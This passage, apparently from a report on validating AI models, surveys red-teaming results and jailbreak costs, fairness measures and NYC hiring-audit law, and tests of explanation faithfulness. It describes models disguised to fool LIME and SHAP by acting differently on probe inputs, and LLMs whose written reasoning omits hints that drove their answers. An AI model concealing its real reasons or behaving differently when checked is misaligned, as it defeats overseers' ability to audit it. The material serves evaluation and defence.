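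### Results from public evaluators

Large competitions come closer to real conditions, because hundreds of people try whatever they think will work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 LLMs. More than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded, or about 3%. But when the researchers built a benchmark from the successful attacks, the success rate was close to 100%. The 3% rate includes all the participants' failed experiments, while a real attacker can start with what worked for others.

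CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading LLMs. They succeeded against every LLM at least once. Participants also had to conceal the attack, so that the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026). A validator who graded only the final reply would have missed these attacks.

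The UK AI Security Institute has also defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested, but this now takes more work, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Experts needed ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests for biological misuse on one system, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Protection was often much weaker for other kinds of misuse. More capable LLMs were not reliably harder to attack, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

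If a skilled attacker can eventually defeat almost any system, the cost of doing so is more informative than a pass or fail. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates that cost for four LLMs. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on each model and looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which it defined as working on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical or cyber attacks. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every area cost an estimated $58, and one for cyber attacks alone cost an estimated $24. The estimate for a universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro was also under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

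FAR.AI says this is "not a certificate of safety". The figures are for a low-effort attacker and the model versions available in July 2026. For some of the LLMs, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten, and $14,000 is not much money for a criminal group or a government.

Even so, these tests can rank systems, because FAR.AI used the same attacks under the same conditions. A gap between $58 and $14,000 would matter to a bank choosing between two LLMs, even if neither figure shows that a system is safe. CAISI's competition supports the idea that such differences are real. Attacks that defeated the more robust LLMs often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was much less likely.

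Testers also find faults that developers can fix. Every weakness that FAR.AI found in July belonged to a known class of attack, and other developers were already using defences against it. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes earlier work in which FAR.AI's testers got past all the real-time safeguards on a new OpenAI system, and OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before release. Finding a fault to fix takes only one successful attack, not an exact success rate.

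Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. A validator under contract can report jailbreaks to its client safely and reliably. If the weakness is in an LLM that the client rents from another company, the contract should also let the validator tell that company.

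## Measuring fairness between groups

A model can be accurate and hard to attack and still reject far more people from one group than from another. Validators measure this disparity in several ways, and the same model can pass one measure and fail another.

### Four measures of fairness

Suppose a lender's model flags applicants as likely to default, and the lender refuses everyone flagged. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of applicants flagged among those who would have repaid. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share not flagged among those who would default.

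| Measure | What the validator compares between groups | Needs recorded outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate, divided by that of the most selected group | No |
| Demographic parity | Selection rates, which should be equal (an impact ratio of 1) | No |
| Equal error rates | False positive and false negative rates | Yes |
| Calibration within groups | How often people with the same score have the outcome | Yes |

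Auditors of hiring tools mostly use the impact ratio, partly because employers don't know how the people they reject would have performed. Auditors can also calculate the ratio without access to the model's internals.

### Why a model cannot satisfy all of them

In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that links the error rates to the base rate *p*, here the share of a group that would default:

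$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct. If a model's only output is whether to flag a person, calibration within groups requires PPV to be the same in every group.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 50% of group A would default but only 30% of group B would. PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups.

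| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Would default | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| Would repay | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |
| Approved | 42% | 65% |

The model flags 70% of the defaulters in each group. With a PPV of 0.6, every three correct flags come with two wrong ones. Group A has more defaulters, so it also gets more wrong flags. It has fewer people who would have repaid, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged. Approval rates also differ, and the impact ratio for group A is only 0.64.

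If the model were good enough, the lender could set separate thresholds to bring group A's false positive rate down to 20% while still catching 70% of its defaulters. But then 78% of flags would be correct in group A and 60% in group B, so the lender would refuse people in group B on weaker evidence. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model is perfect, but it can be small when the base rates are close. With base rates of 31% and 30%, the false positive rates would be 21% and 20%.

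### Which measure should govern

The argument for calibration is that people act on the scores. If a forecast of 20% means a 20% risk in one group and a 30% risk in another, a lender that relies on it will charge the second group too little and may later stop lending to it. The argument for equal error rates is that applicants who would have repaid should not be refused more often in one group than in another. The lender in the example refuses 47% of such applicants in group A and 20% in group B, even though its flags are equally reliable in both groups.

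Both arguments assume that the recorded outcomes are right. In the health model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, costs understated how ill Black patients were. Comparing selection rates does not require such records, which is an advantage where past discrimination may have shaped them. But equal selection rates do not show that the model picked the right people, since a lender could achieve them by approving members of one group at random.

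US employment law considers both whether selection rates differ between groups and whether the selection practice is relevant to the job. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that excludes one group more than another, even without intending to discriminate. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that evidence of such an effect may justify an investigation but does not by itself make the employer's conduct illegal. It also matters whether a less discriminatory procedure would serve the same business need. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) says the central question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these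 laws. She criticises the Trump administration for attacking the doctrine, which a 2025 executive order put under scrutiny.

These positions differ over who should bear the harm from a model's mistakes, and statistics can't settle that. As with thresholds, a validator can at least get the client to choose a measure before testing, and then publish the results for the others too.

### The four-fifths rule and sampling error

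The usual threshold for an impact ratio is 0.8. The EEOC's guidelines treat a group's ratio below that as a sign of adverse impact, but the EEOC calls this four-fifths rule a rule of thumb, not a legal definition of discrimination.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.80, exactly at the threshold. To see how much chance could have affected it, a validator can calculate an approximate 95% interval on a logarithmic scale:

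$$0.80 \times \exp\!\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{40}-\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{50}-\tfrac{1}{100}}\right)$$

This gives an interval of about 0.59 to 1.09, so the tool could strongly favour men or slightly favour women. If it had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed the test. With the same selection rates and 1,000 people in each group, the interval would run from 0.73 to 0.88. With 10,000 in each group, it would run from 0.78 to 0.83.

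Bommasani and colleagues therefore count adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference in selection rates is statistically significant. Their test divides the difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *s* is each group's selection rate, *n* is its number of applicants, and *p̂* is the selection rate of both groups combined. A *z* of at least 1.96 counts as significant. In the example, *z* is 1.42, so the difference is not significant.

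A tool can also pass the four-fifths rule despite a real difference between groups. If it selects 60% of 10,000 men and 54% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. When a tool rejects few people, the rule can miss a large difference in rejection rates. If the tool accepts 98% of men and 96% of women, the ratio is 0.98, although it rejects women twice as often.

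### What New York's law requires

Armilla modelled SkyHive's bias audit on New York City's Local Law 144, which has made many of these ratios public. The law covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit that phrase to cases in which an employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other judgements. Employers decide whether their tools qualify, so a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law.

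New York City's Local Law 144 requires a covered employer to publish a summary of its annual independent audit and to notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but it need not cover age or disability. The employer can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day. Because the law sets no minimum impact ratio, an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can comply fully with it, although the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

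For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers interview half of all applicants, so the disparity among the people they select can be quite different. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, and their averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The lower-scoring group's share above the median is 0.85 times the other group's, but its share in the top 5% is only 0.66 times the other's. If the employer interviewed only the top 5%, the tool would fail the four-fifths rule that it passed in the audit.

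### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for audit results, because the city keeps no public collection of them. They found 116 audits in 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. The 53% figure is weaker evidence of discrimination than it may seem, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios, some for very small groups. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues summarise, found that 96% of the 386 ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would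 have a 56% chance of containing at least one low ratio.

Missing data create uncertainty in the other direction. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more applicants with missing information than with complete information. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of whom the tool selected, and another *x* applicants are unknown, then

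$$\frac{s}{n+x}\;\le\;\text{selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower limit assumes that all the applicants whose group is unknown belonged to this group and that the tool rejected them all. The upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

In the earlier example, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The selection rate for women could then be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, and their impact ratio from 0.53 to 1.20. Of the ratios for which the researchers could calculate this range, 70% had a lower limit below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

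The percentages measure how often the audits cannot rule out a ratio below four-fifths, not how many tools discriminate. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the tool selected 20 of the 50, the possible ratio for women would run from 0.62 to 1.00. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not allow inferred data, so auditors may not guess the missing race or sex from names.

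Some audits did not test the tool on real applicants. The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports did so. The department requires only an explanation of where these data came from. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores have the same distribution in every group, so with enough of them the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the tool does. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

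The published verdicts can also be misleading. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. They also found that 54% of audits contained ratios above 1, which should be impossible under the city's definition. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

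### When auditors pool employers

An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. Gerchick and colleagues think the audits of HireVue's software posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same underlying analyses. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

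Pooling can also cancel out real differences. Sarah Bana, one of Bommasani's co-authors, described a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, as Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports. With 100 applicants per group for each job, the results might look like this:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
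|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warehouse job | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

Bommasani and colleagues found roughly this pattern in records from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratios were about 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants, both above four-fifths.

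The researchers then separately tested each position that had enough applicants who had stated their race. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. These figures include a correction for the false findings that hundreds of tests would produce. Without it, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%. The affected positions were popular and received about 26% of all applications from Black candidates.

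This is strong evidence against relying on a pooled ratio, especially since pymetrics tried to remove such differences from every model. It is weaker evidence about hiring tools in general, because the data come from one vendor's games and about 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. They recommend that auditors calculate ratios for each position, and note that the city's guidance for Local Law 144 does not address the difference between pooled and per-position ratios.

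### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller's office examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and three-quarters never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

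The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is not very convincing, because most of the test complaints did not reach it and its own reviews missed so much. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to find violations without them. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, so it has an interest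 in stricter enforcement.

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had more money and staff and a new research division, and it lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

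Stricter enforcement should produce more and better audits, but a low ratio would still not violate Local Law 144. Discrimination claims go to a different body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, or to court. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

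### Changing only the name

An impact ratio shows that groups fare differently but not why. With an LLM, a validator can test one possible cause by submitting the same résumé twice, changing only the name to suggest a different race or sex. Economists have long sent employers such pairs of applications. An LLM can evaluate tens of thousands of them, and the validator can be sure the qualifications are identical.

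Gao and colleagues tried this on 14 LLMs. Each one judged 24,024 pairs of applicants, identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively white name, for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The LLM had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. Only pairs with different answers affect the gap:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

Here *b* is the number of pairs in which only the applicant with the white name got a "yes", *c* is the number in which only the other applicant did, and *n* is the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, in one case by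 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

The researchers regard a preference in either direction as unequal treatment. They suggest that changes in how developers train models after the initial stage could explain the reversal, but they did not test this. Most of the gaps are too small for the four-fifths rule to detect. If a model gave interviews to 50% of applicants with white names, a gap of 2.1 points would mean an impact ratio of 0.96.

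These results come from one prompt and one-word answers, and a commercial product may use the same LLM differently. The form of the question can matter as much as the person's name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a preregistered test by Vohra and Ravikiran in hiring, lending and medical triage, in which only the names differed. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but the choice between rating and ranking the applicants had effects about as large as those of the demographic groups.

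The result can also depend on which output the validator tests. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older LLMs to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had 12 versions, which suggested different sexes and ethnic groups but kept the same work history, education and skills. All five gave the male versions average salaries about 1% to 3% higher, whether the prompt told the LLM to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. A validator that tested only interview decisions, as Gao and colleagues did, could have missed this difference.

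However, Keita and colleagues changed more than the name. The male versions also included words such as "decisive", and the female versions words such as "empathetic". To separate the effects, they compared versions of 300 résumés that differed only in name, title and pronouns. In the ordinary recruiter's role, three of the four LLMs tested still gave men higher salaries, but in the senior role only one did. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap. A validator that changes several details at once should therefore not attribute the whole difference to sex or race. Even a name alone can suggest a person's education or income.

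A tool can also pass a name test and still have a low impact ratio. Pymetrics scored how applicants played games, so changing their names would not have changed their scores, yet its models had adverse impact in many positions. An LLM that marks down every career break would treat a man and a woman with the same break alike, but it would reject more women if more women had taken one.

### Fairness in the whole hiring decision

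Hiring usually involves several steps, and small differences between groups can multiply. If a screening tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 for women, and the recruiters who interview the remaining candidates have the same ratio, the ratio for the whole process is 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule even though each step passes it. Recruiters may also correct a tool's bias or add their own, and Bommasani and colleagues could not see which happened after pymetrics made its recommendations.

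An LLM can influence a hiring decision without selecting anyone. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes hiring systems in which an LLM summarizes each résumé for a recruiter or another AI system. In nearly a million such summaries, differences linked to the applicant's name came mainly from evaluative language, not from the facts in the résumé. A recruiter who treated every summary alike could still pass the bias on.

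Tools can also affect who applies. Local Law 144 does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply. If such software contacts mostly men, a later screening tool may select men and women at equal rates even though far fewer women had the chance to be screened.

Many employers may also screen the same applicant with one vendor's models. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues estimated that an applicant would have to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. An impact ratio cannot reveal this problem, because the people whom every model rejects may come from any group. To find them, a validator would need records of each applicant's results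 across employers, which the vendor may have but a single employer does not.

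## Testing explanations of model decisions

An impact ratio shows how a group fared, but a refused applicant wants to know what counted against them and whether they can change or dispute it. Banks also want explanations to check a model's logic when they review its conceptual soundness. A credit model that relied on the day of the week people applied would need fixing, even if its forecasts had been accurate so far.

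In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the principal reasons. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, interprets this to mean the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", though the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) addressed lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons, but the CFPB withdrew it in May 2025. The duty seems to be unchanged. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes to the credit rules taking effect in July 2026, and none concerns reasons for refusal.

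An Austrian customer could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the case reached the European Union's top court. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says the explanation of the decision must enable the customer to understand and challenge it. The legal site datenschutz notizen quotes the judgment as requiring an account of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The company need not hand over the algorithm, and Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that private proceedings are possible where trade secrets are at stake.

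Both standards include the word "actually", so the validator has to test whether an explanation is faithful, not just plausible. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did.

### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Suppose a credit model uses only an applicant's income and whether they have missed a payment. Half of all applicants have a low income, half have missed a payment, and the two are unrelated. The model forecasts these risks of default:

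| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| High income | 2% | 10% |
| Low income | 6% | 30% |

The average forecast is 12%. An applicant with a low income and a missed payment gets 30%, so the explanation has to divide 18 percentage points between the two inputs. Among all low-income applicants the average forecast is 18%, so learning about income first adds 6 points and the missed payment then adds 12. In the other order, the missed payment adds 8 points and income adds 10. The Shapley value, which comes from a method for sharing the winnings of a game among its players, is the average over both orders:

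$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12\big[(18-12)+(30-20)\big] = 8, \qquad \phi_{\text{missed}} = \tfrac12\big[(20-12)+(30-18)\big] = 10$$

Ten inputs can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so SHAP, the most common software for this kind of explanation, works from a sample. It replaces some of the applicant's values with typical ones, queries the model, and repeats this with different combinations.

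LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of one applicant and collects the model's forecasts for them. It then fits a weighted sum to those forecasts, giving more influence to the copies closest to the real applicant, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the default number of queries per explanation as 500 for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME, which is expensive if the model is an LLM billed per query.

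### Scoring an explanation

| Score | How a validator calculates it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Compares the simple explanation's forecasts with the model's | Whether the test cases resemble real applicants |
| Stability | Repeats the explanation, or explains a nearly identical applicant | Whether the explanation is right |
| Agreement | Counts the features that two methods both rank near the top | Errors that both methods make |
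| Deletion | Replaces the top-ranked features with typical values and measures the change in the forecast | Features that can stand in for the deleted ones |

An explanation with high fidelity can still have large errors. The best simple sum for the four groups above accounts for 86% of the variation in the model's forecasts. But it gives the safest group a default risk of −2% and the riskiest group 26% instead of 30%, because it leaves out the extra risk when both problems occur together.

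Stability is worth checking because SHAP and LIME both sample at random, so two runs can give the same applicant different reasons. But a stable explanation can still be wrong, since a method that listed income as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable. Deletion tests can fail when a model has more than one reason for a decision. If a lender refuses anyone with either a missed payment or an overdrawn account, an applicant with both would still be refused after one was deleted.

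Some researchers also compare explanations with what people consider important. Rawal and colleagues did this for a model that predicted the results of Indian court appeals, using passages that law students had marked. The average AUROC was 0.74 for SHAP and 0.62 for LIME. They acknowledge that this measures agreement with the students, not the quality of the explanation. An accurate explanation could score poorly if the model relied on something no lawyer would, as it may have.

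None of these scores measures the quality of the decision. If a model rejects women because of their sex and the explanation says so, the explanation is perfectly faithful even though the decision is discriminatory.

### When explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that 84% had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. One response is to train models so that explanation methods agree, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). This may make a model easier to explain, but it also lets a developer raise the agreement score without showing that the shared explanation is correct.

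Some disagreement between explanations is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose income and credit limit rise and fall together. Two equally accurate models could then exist, one relying mainly on income and the other on credit limit. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, so it cannot be both faithful and stable. A lender that retrains its model every quarter could therefore give identical applicants different reasons. Reporting the two features as tied avoids the contradiction but makes the explanation vaguer.

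Outsiders who cannot query a system often train a stand-in on its recorded inputs and outputs, then explain the stand-in. The Markup, a news organisation, audited Amazon's product rankings, and Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit with five different stand-ins. All five had accuracies between 69% and 72%, but their SHAP and LIME explanations varied considerably. Amazon could have disputed any of the findings by choosing another stand-in.

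### A biased model with innocent explanations

A dishonest developer can also manipulate the explanation. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019), the classic demonstration, exploits the fact that both methods query the model with artificial records, which often look unlike real ones.

The researchers first built models that decided purely by race or gender. To disguise them, they trained a detector to distinguish real records from altered copies. When the detector recognised a real record, the disguised model discriminated as before. Otherwise it decided by a harmless feature, such as the size of loan payments relative to income. The table shows how often the disguise removed race or gender from first place in the explanation.

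| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Criminal defendants | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates in US communities | 100% | 100% |
| German loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

The disguise worked less well against SHAP. Models built to fool SHAP matched the original biased model's decisions in only 75% to 91% of real cases, compared with 100% for models built to fool LIME. An attack designed for LIME also failed against SHAP, so using both gives a validator some protection.

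The simplest protection against a misleading explanation is to compare the model's actual decisions across groups. The original models gave one group no favourable decisions at all, so an ordinary impact ratio would have exposed them. Validators should therefore always compare outcomes, even when the explanation looks innocent.

Rawal and colleagues responded with a method that sends the model no artificial records. It uses recorded inputs and decisions to learn how well each feature predicts the decision, including when other features are unknown. When they repeated the attack in ten experiments, their method ranked the hidden race or gender feature first in more than 89% of explanations each time, while SHAP and LIME did so in at most 5% in all but one case. However, the attack was designed for SHAP and LIME, so these results do not show how well the new method would withstand an attack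 designed for it.

The method can also make a variable look important when the model never received it. If a lender's model uses only postcodes, and postcodes are closely related to race, race may look important. That result would be useful in an investigation of discrimination, but a refusal notice that listed race as a factor "actually scored" would be wrong.

Regulators may still find it valuable. Rawal and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as letting regulators see test data and outputs, but not always letting them submit new inputs. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the Act's high-risk rules will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

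### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

Even an accurate explanation may not show an applicant how much changing one input would change the forecast. In the earlier example, low income accounted for 8 points of the forecast, but a high income would cut the forecast by 20 points, from 30% to 10%. The figures differ because the Shapley value measures income's share of the gap between the applicant's forecast and the average forecast, not the effect of changing income alone.

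A feature can receive a value of zero even when it matters a great deal. Suppose a model uses only debt, and an applicant's forecast equals the average forecast. The difference to be divided among the features is then zero, so debt gets a value of zero, however steeply the forecast rises with each extra dollar owed.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their result covers methods whose values add up to the forecast minus the average and which treat separate effects separately, including SHAP. For any value such a method assigns to a feature, there are two models that fit it, one in which raising the feature raises the forecast and one in which it lowers it. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot be sure of beating a guess:

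$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If a test based on attributions is guaranteed to catch at least 70% of the models in which more debt raises the risk, it can't also be guaranteed to clear more than 30% of the models in which more debt doesn't raise the risk.

The proof concerns the worst case among flexible models such as neural networks, and real models might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether SHAP could identify which way to change a feature, or whether the feature mattered at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other simpler methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images. Traditional scorecards that only add up points do not have this problem, because attributions describe them exactly.

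They recommend querying the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would have helped an applicant, a lender can change the income and run the model again. Broader questions need more queries. For a model whose forecasts change fairly gradually, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would have a better than 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. A validator with access to the model's internals can calculate its gradient, the rate at which the forecast changes with each input. This gives a reliable answer for very small changes.

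### The reasoning an LLM writes down

An LLM can explain its answers in words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. But this reasoning is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways written reasoning can mislead, each of which needs its own test.

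| What may happen | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The LLM settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Writing gives the LLM room to calculate, but the words do not describe the calculation | Cut or alter the reasoning, and check whether the answer changes |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the reasoning, and check whether performance falls |

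Anthropic researchers used the first kind of test in a 2025 experiment. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when the hint changed the answer, Claude acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. An LLM that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

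Young repeated the test on 12 LLMs with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that changed to match one. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not reliably higher for larger models. Across all models, it was 79% when the hint was an illicitly obtained answer key, but only 36% when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

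These rates depend heavily on how the researcher runs the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's version, almost twice its earlier rate, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The rates also depend on the grading method. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the acknowledgement rate was 54% under one method and 97% under another. A buyer therefore cannot compare faithfulness rates from different studies.

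The result also depends on whether the validator can see the model's reasoning or only its final answers. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87% of reasoning traces but only 29% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%, so a validator that saw only the answers would have missed every mention.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because an LLM might accurately report the steps that led to its answer but leave out what first led it toward that answer. The objection is reasonable, though the experiments behind it used only small LLMs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that existing tests overlook how much an LLM's answers vary between runs. Young asked each question once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance. A validator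 can measure this variation by repeating the question without the hint.

### Using an explanation to predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a different approach, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the LLM will do next. They asked 18 LLMs to make judgements such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other LLMs then predicted the same LLM's answer for a similar case that differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

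$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The gain is the percentage by which the error rate falls, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%. The 18 LLMs had gains of 11% to 37%. Their own explanations were more useful than those written by other LLMs that had given the same answer, even when the other LLMs were stronger. This suggests that LLMs have some knowledge of their own decisions.

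However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all the predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men, so the decision apparently depended on sex even though the explanation sounded neutral.

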